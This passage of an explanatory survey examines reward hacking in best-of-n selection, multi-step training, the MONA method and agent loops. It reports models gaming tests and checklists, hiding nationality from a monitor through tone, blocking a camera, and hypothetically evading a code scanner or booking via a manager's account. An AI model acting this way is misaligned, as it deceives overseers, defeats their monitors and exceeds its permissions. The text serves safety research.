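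Developers often put a safety filter in front of the scorer, so the system rejects drafts that look unsafe and then releases the highest-scoring one left. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show that selection can magnify the filter's mistakes. If 1% of a model's drafts are unsafe but pass the filter and outscore every safe draft, the system releases an unsafe output at least 63% of the time with 100 drafts and 99% of the time with 500. A filter that looks very accurate on average can still let through that 1%.

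They tested this on 714 prompts from collections designed to elicit harmful answers. For each prompt, they drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, filtered them with Meta's Llama Guard 3 and ranked those that passed with a reward model called Beaver. A separate classifier then labeled the selected response safe or unsafe. Among cases where at least one response passed the filter, the share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% with one response to 13.4% with 256.

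With a different reward model, Skywork, the share of unsafe selections fell to 6.8%. The drafts, filter and safety labels were the same, so the difference came from how the two reward models ranked the drafts. In about 1.6% of cases, no safe draft passed the filter, so either reward model would have selected an unsafe one. In another 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, a safe draft was available but an unsafe one scored higher.

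Wachi and colleagues also tried a softened form of selection that limits how strongly the system can favour any draft. With this method, the worst-case limit on unsafe selections no longer grows with the number of drafts. But with Skywork it selected an unsafe response 8.7% of the time, more often than ordinary best-of-n, because it gave less weight to a ranking that favoured safe drafts.

It therefore makes sense to test the filter and the scorer together, with the number of drafts the system will actually use, because accuracy measured on single drafts can miss the problem entirely. Even a joint test covers only independent drafts, and Wachi and colleagues warn that search which repeatedly steers towards high scores might magnify the filter's mistakes even more.

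### Single outputs with lasting effects

These limits all apply to how often a bad output appears, not to how much damage one output can do after its release. MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results, since ten times an enormous expected harm is even worse.

A program can keep acting long after it is selected. Suppose the office asks for a script that resolves scheduling conflicts. The system drafts sixteen scripts, runs each on a copy of last month's calendars, and releases the one that leaves the fewest conflicts. The winning script leaves no conflicts because it cancels one of any two overlapping meetings. After someone installs it, it checks the calendars every hour and keeps cancelling meetings that overlap.

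Selection ended before the script took any real action, but the script is itself a controller and will keep cancelling meetings until someone stops it. This can happen even if neither the generator nor the selector gave any weight to what happens next month.

A released program could also be a more powerful optimizer than the system that wrote it. MIRI discusses a similar objection to agents that aim only for a good enough result: such an agent might build a maximizer because that is an effective way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer avoids this if building a maximizer is a bizarre action in its starting distribution. This is less reassuring for a coding assistant, because people routinely ask for software that searches for the highest value of something. If a tenth of the drafts contain such a program, the upper limit on the chance of releasing one is sixteen times a tenth, which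 is greater than 1 and therefore no constraint.

A plan can affect events just as far ahead, although people have to carry it out. Suppose a hospital uses best-of-n to choose a twelve-month plan for moving its patient records, and the plan has the hospital switch off the old system before anyone has tested the new one under full load. The staff may spot the mistake and change the plan in month three. But they can correct only the errors they recognise, and a scorer that rates plans by how convincing they look will favour plans whose errors are hard to recognise.

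If the hospital selects one complete plan from sixteen, no kind of plan becomes more than sixteen times as likely. If it instead selects each of the twelve monthly parts separately from sixteen options, the limit rises to 16¹², which is too high to matter in practice.

A persuasive message can influence someone as soon as they read it. Suppose the scheduling system drafts sixteen messages asking the colleague to move the Thursday appointment, then sends the one that a scorer forecasts is most likely to get the colleague to agree. If each draft has a 2% chance of inventing an urgent deadline, and drafts that do so always score highest, the system sends a message with an invented deadline 28% of the time. The colleague may then cancel a medical appointment, and a correction the next day may come too late to get it back. A scorer that checked every claim against the calendar would catch the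 invented deadline, but it would miss a message that used only true statements to frighten the colleague into agreeing.

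## How does training over several steps create incentives between them?

Unlike best-of-n, training changes the model itself. When an episode has several steps, that change depends on which rewards the training algorithm counts toward each action. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts every reward that follows an action in the episode, including rewards for much later actions. Training can therefore make an early action more common because that action makes a later reward easier to get.

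Suppose a coding model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The developers reward the tests for being correct and the program for passing them. Thorough tests earn a slightly higher reward than easy ones, but they catch bugs in the program, whereas almost any program passes easy tests. With invented numbers, the rewards might look like this:

| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Return |
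|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Easy | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

A policy gradient method, a simple kind of training algorithm, tries both kinds of tests, adds up the rewards that followed each, and compares the totals with their average. The average is 1.65, and the easy tests score 0.15 above it while the thorough ones score 0.15 below, so the algorithm adjusts the model to write easy tests more often. If it counted only the reward for the tests, the average would be 0.85, the thorough tests would score 0.05 above it, and the model would learn to write those.

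With a discount factor γ, the return is 0.9 + 0.6γ for thorough tests and 0.8 + γ for easy ones, so easy tests give the higher return whenever γ is above 0.25. The model can learn to write easy tests without planning to. It may write a few by chance, and training then makes them more common because of the rewards that followed. After enough training, the model reliably writes tests that are easy for it to pass.

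### Replacing later rewards with a forecast

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method that Farquhar and colleagues published in January 2025, removes this cross-step incentive. They distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, an agent gets a high reward for an undesired action. In multi-step reward hacking, it gets a high return by following an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which were jointly necessary for that return but individually insufficient.

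The easy tests fit the multi-step definition. On their own, they earn less reward than thorough tests, and a careless program would fail thorough tests. The return of 1.8 requires both the easy tests and a program that takes advantage of them.

Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step hacks more dangerous than single-step ones, partly because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones. A long series of actions can also lead to situations that no person has seen, where nobody can tell whether a high reward reflects good work. MONA is therefore meant to leave developers with only single-step hacks, on the assumption that people can judge one action more easily than a long strategy.

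In each situation s, ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + the expected sum of later rewards.

MONA trains it to maximize

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A(s, a) is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The expected later rewards come from trying actions and finding out which ones pay. Approval comes from the overseer's judgement, before anyone has seen the results. An agent trained with MONA can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer. In the coding example, an overseer who thinks thorough tests are worth 0.5 to the project and easy tests 0.1 would bring the totals to 1.4 and 0.9.

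Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about these incentives, using the causal influence diagrams that Everitt and colleagues used to identify control incentives. When an ordinary agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive on the situation the action leads to and on every later situation and reward in the episode. A MONA agent has one only on the situation immediately produced by its action, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof follows from the arrows in the diagrams. In ordinary training, arrows lead from the action through each later situation to a reward that counts toward the agent's objective. In MONA, later rewards don't count toward the objective for the current action, and no later situation or reward leads to anything that does.

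The theorem nearly restates the method, but it makes two limits explicit. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by persuading the overseer that easy tests are thorough. The diagram also has no arrow from later events to the approval, so the theorem doesn't apply if the overseer waits to see what happens before giving approval.

### Tests that are too easy

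Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. The two methods received the same feedback in each environment and differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions.

In the first environment, which is the basis for the coding example, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem and wrote ten tests. A fixed copy of the same model rated each test for validity and correctness, but not for coverage, which is how much of the problem the tests checked. The model then wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed. Training used 649 problems. Evaluation used another 500, each with ten to twenty reliable tests that the model never saw.

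In ten training runs per method, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning got a higher observed return than the MONA-trained model, but its programs did worse on the reliable tests. It had learned to write tests that were correct but so easy that a program could pass them without solving the full problem. The MONA-trained model had also tried easy tests during training, so it hadn't avoided the hack merely by never coming across it.

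The test reward gave no credit for coverage, so MONA didn't directly reward thorough tests. It only stopped rewarding easy tests for making the next step easier. That was enough here, probably because a language model asked for tests already writes fairly varied ones. The test reward also counted only a tenth as much as the program reward, so an ordinary agent would lose little reward by writing worse tests.

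The results are harder to generalize because the researchers told Gemini that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They did this because Gemini was already so good at such problems that training would have had little to improve. They believe the instruction subtly affected how the model explored and learned.

### A hidden signal about nationality

In the second environment, the model processed invented loan applications in two steps. It first summarized an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only the summary. A monitoring model penalized any mention of or hint at nationality in the summary. The decision earned +1 if it matched the correct answer and −1 otherwise.

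The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow agreed with the correct answer in 70% of cases and nationality agreed in every case. A model that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An average well above that means the summary passes on information about nationality.

In all five runs, ordinary training raised the model's score above this limit to near-perfect, while the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. To check the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application and kept the original correct answer. The model's score then fell sharply, so it was using nationality to make its decisions. MONA-trained models scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing it made no difference to them.

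One pair of summaries shows how the signal worked. The applicant in both was a 38-year-old teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary presented these figures as a low debt-to-income ratio. When it described her as English, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. The correct answer was to accept the Welsh applicant and reject the English one. Neither summary mentioned nationality, but the model had learned to convey it through tone.

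In one experiment, the researchers also reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. They found by accident that the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training, and that this shaped what it learned.

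Farquhar and colleagues conclude that developers who train against a monitor shouldn't also train on the full return unless they can accept hidden reasoning. The experiment shows that rewarding the final decision can produce a signal the monitor misses. But the signal also appeared when the monitor rewarded openness, so the experiment is weak evidence that the penalty taught the model to hide anything.

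The researchers also tested whether this was really a multi-step hack, since a favourable summary might make any reader more willing to lend, without any cooperation from the second step. They used a frozen decision-maker, a model that makes the second decision but never learns. They found that ordinary training first produced a hack that needed little coordination between the steps, and later produced a better one that did need it.

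### Blocking the camera

The third environment is a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first as well.

The second box is worth 1, so the hack increases total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra moves. Episodes last at most 50 moves, so an agent that can complete the hack should always do so. The early moves earn no immediate reward, so training can favour them only if it counts the reward from later boxes.

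This environment is simple enough to compute the best action for every position, looking ahead any chosen number of moves. Farquhar and colleagues set the approval equal to the expected score of an agent that pushes in one box and stops. With this approval and a horizon of one move, the agent did what the designers wanted. As the horizon grew, it increasingly blocked the camera.

The researchers then added random errors to the approval. The agent now often failed at the task with a very short horizon and had to look further ahead to do well. Even with large errors, it did well without hacking at a range of horizons. With no approval at all, it needed a longer horizon to solve the task but hacked less than with very noisy approval, so poor approval can be worse for safety than none.

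In two of three runs on the same grid, a neural network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to block the camera, while MONA taught the network to push in a single box. MONA also made the hack rarer in a network that started out hacking every time, which is useful evidence that it can remove an existing habit.

### The hack returns with a frozen model

Human forecasts are expensive and often wrong, so developers might prefer to base approval on results. They could let the agent take its step, have a frozen model finish the task, and use the final reward as the approval for the agent's step. The agent is still optimised over a single step, and because it has no part in the later ones, it can't gain by coordinating with its own future behaviour.

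In a test by Farquhar and colleagues in the loan environment, the agent wrote a summary, a frozen model decided on the loan, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The multi-step hack returned. The agent learned to express the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions followed that tone. Changing the nationality on an application again changed how well the decisions scored. This did not happen when the approval came from a language model that judged the summary without seeing a decision.

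The coding example shows why the short horizon didn't help. Suppose a frozen programmer scores 0.6 on thorough tests and 1.0 on easy ones, and developers use these scores as approval. The agent then gets 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 for thorough tests and 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 for easy ones, the same returns as in ordinary training. Setting γ to zero doesn't change this comparison because the agent now receives the whole amount at the first step.

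In the theorem's terms, the frozen model adds a chain of arrows from the summary to the frozen model's decision to the approval. The agent therefore has a control incentive on that decision, even though a different model makes it. Freezing the other model stops it from learning to cooperate, but the agent can still learn what influences it.

This matters beyond one experiment because several published methods generate step-level feedback automatically from outcomes. Developers who used them could reward every step, train with γ = 0, and still reinforce the hacks that MONA was designed to avoid. Training on immediate reward is therefore not enough, because the approval also has to depend on how good the action looks to the overseer rather than on its outcome.

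The experiment covers only one environment, in which the frozen model happened to respond to tone in a way the agent could use. A decision-maker that ignored tone would have blocked this signal, although the agent could then have found another.

### From forecasts to outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues rank the possible sources of approval by how much they depend on what the agent achieves. They expect safety to decrease roughly as this dependence increases.

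1. The overseer imagines finishing the task themselves and approves of the action if it would help them. This is among the safest options, but the agent can learn only strategies the overseer could carry out.
2. The overseer forecasts how useful the action will be if the agent continues. People can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have come up with or carried out, so this allows more strategies. The main experiments used this kind of approval, and the researchers expect it to be the right choice in many cases.
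3. The overseer delegates the forecast to a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. Traders in the loan example might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it would succeed.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a realistic simulation and bases the approval on the result. This blocks hacks that the overseer would almost never complete, but the agent can learn to nudge them into completing one unknowingly. The frozen decision-maker in the loan experiment is an example.
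5. The agent itself finishes the task in a simulation. With a perfect simulation, this gives much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect one at least can't reward hacks that depend on details it leaves out.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, and the overseer calculates the approval from the rewards that follow. This is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name.

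The important change comes with the fourth source, when approval starts to depend on what happens after the action. But a good enough forecaster can cause similar problems with the earlier sources, because an accurate forecast of a flawed reward will favour actions that exploit the flaw. It is therefore better for the overseer to ask the forecaster "Is this a fair and useful summary?" than "Will this loan decision earn a high reward?"

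Letting the overseer see some results of the agent's actions may still be harmless. In a discussion of their blog post about MONA, Farquhar and colleagues considered an agent that books a restaurant table by clicking through a website. They recommended letting the overseer see the page that appears immediately after each click, because this seems safe and would prevent many silly mistakes. If the overseer wrongly approves a click on the menu, they can approve going back at the next step. The agent might be inefficient, but it could still book the table.

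### Loops without cross-step incentives

The camera agent acts in a loop, and its moves have lasting effects. If it puts a box in front of the camera, the box stays there and determines what the agent can do ten moves later. Ordinary training gives the agent an incentive to put the box there for the sake of those later moves. MONA doesn't, although the box has the same physical effects under both kinds of training.

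Training an agent that acts in a loop therefore doesn't necessarily create cross-step incentives. Whether a coding agent's training created them depends on how its developers assigned credit. It isn't enough to know that the agent makes two hundred tool calls, or that it was rewarded at every step, since the ordinary agents in all three experiments also had step-level rewards. Step-level feedback, often called process supervision, removes cross-step incentives only if each reward is credited only to its own step.

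A horizon of a few steps is harder to analyse than a horizon of one. Suppose an agent counts rewards at the current step and the next. Its action at step 1 then depends on what it expects to do at step 2, and training shaped its behaviour at step 2 partly with the reward at step 3. The reward at step 3 can therefore indirectly influence the action at step 1. Farquhar and colleagues expect this influence to be milder than in ordinary training but say its effects are hard to predict.

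A longer horizon doesn't always produce a higher return. In one small decision problem, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that looks better after two steps turns out badly at the third. A myopic agent can also find a good long-term strategy, or a hack, by luck.

Removing an incentive from training also doesn't guarantee that the finished agent will avoid the behaviour it encouraged. Each step towards a hack might look best to the overseer. A capable agent might also have goals that differ from its reward, reason about its own situation, and take an action now that commits its later selves to those goals. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a reasonable concern and connect it to Ngo's objections to myopic training. MONA wouldn't reward such behaviour for its later payoff, but the agent could still develop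 a tendency towards it while learning other abilities that training does reward.

### What an agent gives up

An agent trained with MONA will usually get a lower observed return because MONA, unlike ordinary training, doesn't maximize that return. If the rewards are accurate, this is a real loss. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer rating moves in advance would probably have disapproved of it, so it would have been hard to teach with MONA.

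MONA agents can still outperform the people who supervise them. Suppose the approval for each action is the expected score of a human expert who takes over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert on the observed reward, because at each step it picks the action that would leave the expert best placed, which is at least as good as the expert's own choice. An agent that only imitates the expert cannot improve in this way.

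A related theorem shows that MONA can match the best strategy for getting reward if the overseer's approval is ideal, meaning that it equals the expected later reward under that strategy. In the coding example, the ideal approval is 0.6 for thorough tests and 1.0 for easy ones, which again favors the easy tests. The theorem is reassuring about MONA's capability when the reward is correct, but if the reward is flawed, MONA protects against the flaw only when the overseer's approval differs from this ideal in a way that favors the intended behavior.

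The researchers designed MONA for systems whose hacks people could no longer detect. They advise against using it for current systems and recommend better monitoring first. In one of their scenarios, an agent meant to earn money by using a computer discovers that it can send out ransomware, but the overseer has a scanner that checks outgoing code. Ordinary training might teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the compressed version earns money without a penalty. With MONA, compressing the code brings no extra approval unless the overseer sees some benefit in it, even if the overseer has never considered that compression could evade the scanner.

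### Single-step hacks and the size of a step

MONA does not discourage an action that gets an undeserved reward immediately. In the coding environment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each of the ten tests and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The tests were in the model's prompt, so writing that program took only one step.

A penalty for long programs, set at 0.002 per character, removed the incentive for this hack. An extra 100 characters lowered the reward by 0.2, as much as failing two of the ten tests. The researchers could make this ordinary fix to the reward because they could see what the model was doing. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to notice and fix in this way, but they present this as a practical judgement, not a proven result.

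Rewards for individual steps can also create new hacks. *OpenReward* (2025) describes training a model to judge long answers after using tools to look for evidence. The model searched too much when its developers rewarded tool use whether or not the verdict was correct, and too little when they rewarded only the verdict. They got better results by rewarding tool use only when the verdict was correct. But MONA rules out this solution, because it makes the reward for each search depend on the outcome.

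Whether a hack takes one step or several depends partly on where developers draw the boundaries between steps. If a model wrote the tests and the program in a single response and got one score for both, training would reinforce the easy tests together with the program. The hack would then take a single step, and MONA would no longer help. Developers have some control over this because they can ask for the tests first and rate them separately.

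Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable damage. This may allow quite long steps for a weak agent but require very short ones for a highly capable agent, and nobody knows how short. Within that limit, they suggest using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. Very small steps are also a problem, because it is hard to tell whether a single click is a good idea. For the computer-using agent, they advised that if each action were only about ten tokens long, the overseer should rate perhaps a hundred actions together.

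A variation on the camera experiment tested how the length of a hack affects the safe horizon. It used four partly transparent boxes, so that the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the agent needed, the further ahead it could look without hacking. By the same reasoning, a hack that takes many actions leaves room for larger steps, but developers have to choose the step size without knowing how many actions the easiest hack will take.

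### Tests since 2025

MONA has had little independent testing. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the neural-network version of the camera experiment using the original researchers' released data. After ordinary training, the agent hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never hacked, and it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath did not repeat the original training at full length, so these figures confirm what the released data contain but are not a new replication.

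Heath also tried replacing the perfect approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of a hack, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and failed the task in nearly all other cases.

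This result provides little evidence about safety, because the agent couldn't push a box into a hole and so had no way to cheat at it. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the results come from a single run. Longer training might have produced either the intended behaviour or the hack. The design also gives up part of MONA's appeal. MONA is meant to work even when the overseer can't recognise a hack, but a classifier that predicts hacking needs examples of hacking to learn from.

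Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, report experiments that bear on a possible alternative to MONA, though they did not test MONA itself. They turned a set of safety-related grid games into text and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to play four of them. In two of the four, the models learned from an observed reward that differed from a hidden reward, which measured what the designers wanted. Before training, the models did badly on both rewards. Training raised the observed reward more than the hidden one.

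In a boat race, for example, the model earned a reward for crossing arrows on the track in the right direction. It learned to step on and off a single arrow without completing a lap. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the observed reward rose to about 22 while the hidden reward ended near zero, compared with about 50 for completing laps. This fits the definition of a multi-step hack because stepping off the arrow earns no arrow reward and only helps by letting the model step on again. However, the hack takes only two moves, and anyone watching could spot it.

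Çağatan and Zhao suspected that the training method, GRPO, was partly responsible because it scores whole episodes and gives little separate credit to the steps within them. They therefore tested GiGPO, which also compares different actions taken from the same situation, on two other games. It changed neither result. In one of these games, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, and the model learned to take the shortcut with either method.

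They attribute this to poor exploration, since the model settled on the shortcut before finding the safe path, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the supervisor is absent, the safe path is longer and the shortcut carries no penalty, so a model that had explored both would still get more observed reward from the shortcut. More precise credit assignment helps an algorithm work out which action led to a reward, but it doesn't stop the algorithm from rewarding an early action for its later payoff or correct a reward that favours the wrong path.

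GPT-5-mini also used the hack in the boat race, without any training on the game. It moved back and forth between two cells to collect the same reward, and continued after noting in its reasoning that it was doing so.

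## Can an agent loop optimize across steps without any training?

GPT-5-mini's weights did not change while it went back and forth on the boat-race track. An agent loop can still raise a score over many steps, because each result enters the prompt for the next call. If the score leaves out something people care about, the same process can make that thing worse.

This is called in-context reward hacking. Alexander Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt used the term in *Feedback loops with language models drive in-context reward hacking* (2024), and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also treats the problem as separate from reward hacking during training. It can happen in two ways.

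A model can use feedback to refine its output. Suppose the scheduling agent has to remind 100 people to answer an invitation, and it sees how many reply to each reminder. Its messages get nastier as the replies increase. A polite reminder gets 40 replies, the next mentions a deadline and gets 50, and the third hints at consequences for anyone who doesn't reply and gets 65.

A model can also change its approach after an obstacle. If the booking system refuses a room because the agent lacks permission, the error message is added to the prompt, and on the next call the model may book the room through a manager's account. It had no reason to try this on the first call, because the ordinary route still seemed available.

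### Experiments from 2024

The tweet experiment by Alexander Pan and his co-authors belongs to the first kind. A model repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement from simulated readers, and the tweets became more toxic. This could have happened even with a perfectly accurate engagement score, because the score didn't measure toxicity.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested whether the score itself could become unreliable. One model acted as both author and judge of 23 college application essays for five rounds. The judge graded the current essay from 1 to 10 and wrote comments, and the author revised it. Three human annotators then graded each version using the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay.

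With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both scores kept rising only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 grade each essay without the earlier dialogue, and these grades stayed close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from grading the essays with the earlier dialogue in context.

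The gap also depended on how many earlier rounds the author and judge saw. It appeared when both saw the same number, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The team suspected that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. A flaw in the model alone can't fully explain the gap, because the judge without the shared history had the same flaws.

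McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, tested whether models would start to game a task after reflecting on a low score. In one task, the model had to check whether every item on a list was complete before an expensive training run. Some items were unfinished and it was too late to finish them, so the model could get a high reward only by editing the list to make the work look complete. After a failed attempt, the model saw its reward, reflected on how to do better, and tried again with the earlier attempts still in its prompt.

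GPT-4o-mini gamed this task in 2% of these sequences, but never in 10,000 separate attempts without reflection. GPT-4o gamed it in 0.2% of separate attempts. With reflection, models other than GPT-4o-mini gamed it at rates as high as 97%, and the more capable models needed fewer rounds to get there.

The more capable model did better in the essay study but worse in this one. This may be because the essay gap depends on the judge making a mistake, which better judges do less often, while the checklist task rewards finding a trick.

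The checklist setup was also unusually tempting. The prompt told the model that developers were training it with reinforcement learning and described how they would score it. Honest work could not earn the high reward. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use. On the hardest task, where the model had to rewrite the code that computed its reward, it never succeeded through reflection alone.

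### Independent samples and successive revisions

The GPT-4o-mini result directly compares sampling with revising. If a model games none of 10,000 independent attempts, its true rate is probably below 0.03%. At that rate, it would need at least 67 independent attempts to have a 2% chance of gaming once. When McKee-Reid and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini across all the tasks, each sequence had only five or ten attempts.

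In best-of-n, every draft comes from the same distribution, p(y | x), where x is the prompt. With successive revisions, the t-th draft comes from

p(y | x, y₁, r₁, …, yₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁),

where r₁ is the score or comment on the first draft, and so on. Each draw changes the distribution of the next.

The factor-of-n bound on bad outputs therefore no longer applies. For revisions, the chance of releasing something from a bad set A is at most

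p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ,

where pₜ is the overall chance that the t-th revision falls in A. Nothing ties p₅ to p₁. An output with a one-in-a-million chance in the first draft could have an even chance in the fifth, if the feedback in between pointed towards it.

A toy example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a reminder has ten sentences, the model makes each one alarming with probability 0.1, and the score is the number of alarming sentences. A system that draws complete reminders independently would need ten billion of them, on average, to get one in which all ten sentences are alarming. A system that rewrites one calm sentence at a time, and keeps the change only if the score rises, would need only about 90 rewrites on average, because the first draft has nine calm sentences on average and each takes about ten rewrites.

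The model's odds of writing an alarming sentence never changed in the second system. Each decision compared two existing scores, and no part of the process accounted for any later rewrite.

### A feedback effect or a plan?

When a loop's score climbs, there are two quite different explanations.

Every call may be myopic. The call that writes the third reminder optimizes for replies to that reminder and gives no weight to the fourth. Replies still climb from 40 to 65 because each call starts from the last result. This is a feedback effect without a cross-step incentive, since earlier outputs influence later scores but no call selects its output for that influence.

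Alternatively, the prompt may state a long-run goal and the model may plan for it. If the scheduling agent is told to get as many replies as possible over ten reminders, it might use the first one to collect everyone's phone number. That reminder would get few replies, but it would make later ones more effective. The model would be choosing an early output for its effect on later steps. Training over several steps can create an incentive to do this, but a sentence in the prompt may be enough if the model is good at following instructions.

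In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), Claude Opus 5 improves a program over many sessions. Each session reads a log of the earlier ones, picks one change, tests it against a scorer and saves the result. Only the saved code and notes carry over between sessions, not the conversation. The score could rise over many sessions even if each session chose its change only for its immediate effect. A session could also write a tool or a note that didn't improve the current score but helped later sessions.

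The best evidence that myopic training doesn't prevent the feedback effect comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to revise programs. In each training example, the model saw a partial history of earlier attempts and test results, then wrote one new program. It was rewarded only for that program's score on hidden tests, which amounts to training with γ = 0.

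In use, the models revised their programs for up to eight turns and saw one failed test after each turn. Their results kept improving beyond the third turn, although the histories they trained on covered at most three turns. Their training had never rewarded an early program for making a later one better.

The team then supplied wrong feedback by swapping the expected answers of two tests in each of 184 problems, so that a correct program would fail both. All six models tested got worse over the turns. One COBALT-trained model, based on Qwen3 8B, solved 47.0% of the problems at first and 41.4% by the last turn.

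GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also got worse, in different ways. GPT-5 tended to change its program to fit the latest test, then undo the change when it got a correct test. Claude's errors more often built up from turn to turn. For most of the models, the most common failure was to treat their first reading of the problem as mistaken and solve a different problem.

Sacrificing one turn for a later one would have helped little in this task, because a model could completely replace a bad program on the next turn. Planning is therefore an unlikely explanation for the decline. However, the experiment can't rule out every influence from the models' earlier training, because the team controlled only the last stages.

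Myopic training could also reduce the problem. When the team added wrong test results to the training histories, still rewarding one program at a time, the Qwen3 model improved by 2.8 points over the eight turns instead of declining. A judge model classed 85 edits as reward hacking, down from 855. However, the Qwen3 model did slightly worse on a separate set of coding problems, perhaps because it had also become slower to accept correct feedback.

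### Observations that would tell them apart

A rising score is consistent with both explanations, so a test has to change the loop. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. For a loop, this suggests changing how the current output affects later rounds while keeping that output's current score the same.

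Suppose the model can choose between two first reminders. Reminder A scores 7 now and allows a score of 7 in the next round. Reminder B scores 5 now but makes a score of 10 possible. The totals are 14 and 15, so a model that plans for the total should choose B, and a myopic one should choose A. If we then truthfully tell the model that nothing will carry over to the second round because it involves different people, the planning model should switch to A, while the myopic one has no reason to change.

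| Change to the loop | If every call is myopic | If the model plans ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The first output no longer affects later rounds | It makes the same first choice | It stops giving up score in the first round |
| The prompt leaves out earlier outputs and scores | The scores stop climbing | It may still give up score in the first round |

The first round is especially informative because feedback can't have affected the model yet. If a model accepts a lower score in round one, but not when nothing carries over to later rounds, it is very probably planning.

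The opposite result is weaker evidence, as an experiment with "myopic traps" shows. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents, mostly running on Llama 3.1 8B, answer questions by moving through a network of linked facts. A myopic trap was a first move that scored best on its own but led to a poor part of the network. Agents that chose each move by its immediate score often took the trap. Beam search did little to prevent this, but simulating a few moves ahead prevented much of it. When the experimenters forced the right first move, all the methods did about equally well, and when they forced the trap, all of them failed.

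Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing by immediate scores can forfeit an arbitrarily large reward. In their proof, the move that scores higher leads to no reward, while the other leads to a reward of M, where M can be any size.

But an agent that cares about later results may still fall into a trap because it fails to foresee them. The paper also treats step-by-step reasoning as greedy by definition, whereas a language model can think several moves ahead before it makes one. The paper's results apply only to agents that choose by the immediate score, and whether a given model does so has to be tested.

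*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) presents a way to distinguish a model that gives future gains little weight from one that sometimes fails to consider them. The method uses a model's choices in three games about shared resources to estimate its preferences, its discount factor δ, and the probability ω that it decides on the immediate gain alone. A model that always gives the future half weight will show a different pattern over many choices from one that ignores the future in half of its decisions. The method also allows for lapses and for a habit of repeating the last action. It predicted new choices better than a version that assumed perfect planning. It has not yet been used on agent loops that optimize a score, and its estimates depend on what it assumes about the other player.

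GPT-5-mini's back-and-forth in the boat race could be habit, even though it looks like a two-move plan. The prompt included the model's last four steps, and it may simply have continued the pattern. Çağatan and Zhao gave Qwen3-235B-Thinking the same prompt, which didn't state a goal, and it completed laps. It also earned more of the observed reward, 24.1 against GPT-5-mini's 9.4, so if GPT-5-mini was planning to maximize that reward, it planned badly.

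### Coding agents in 2026

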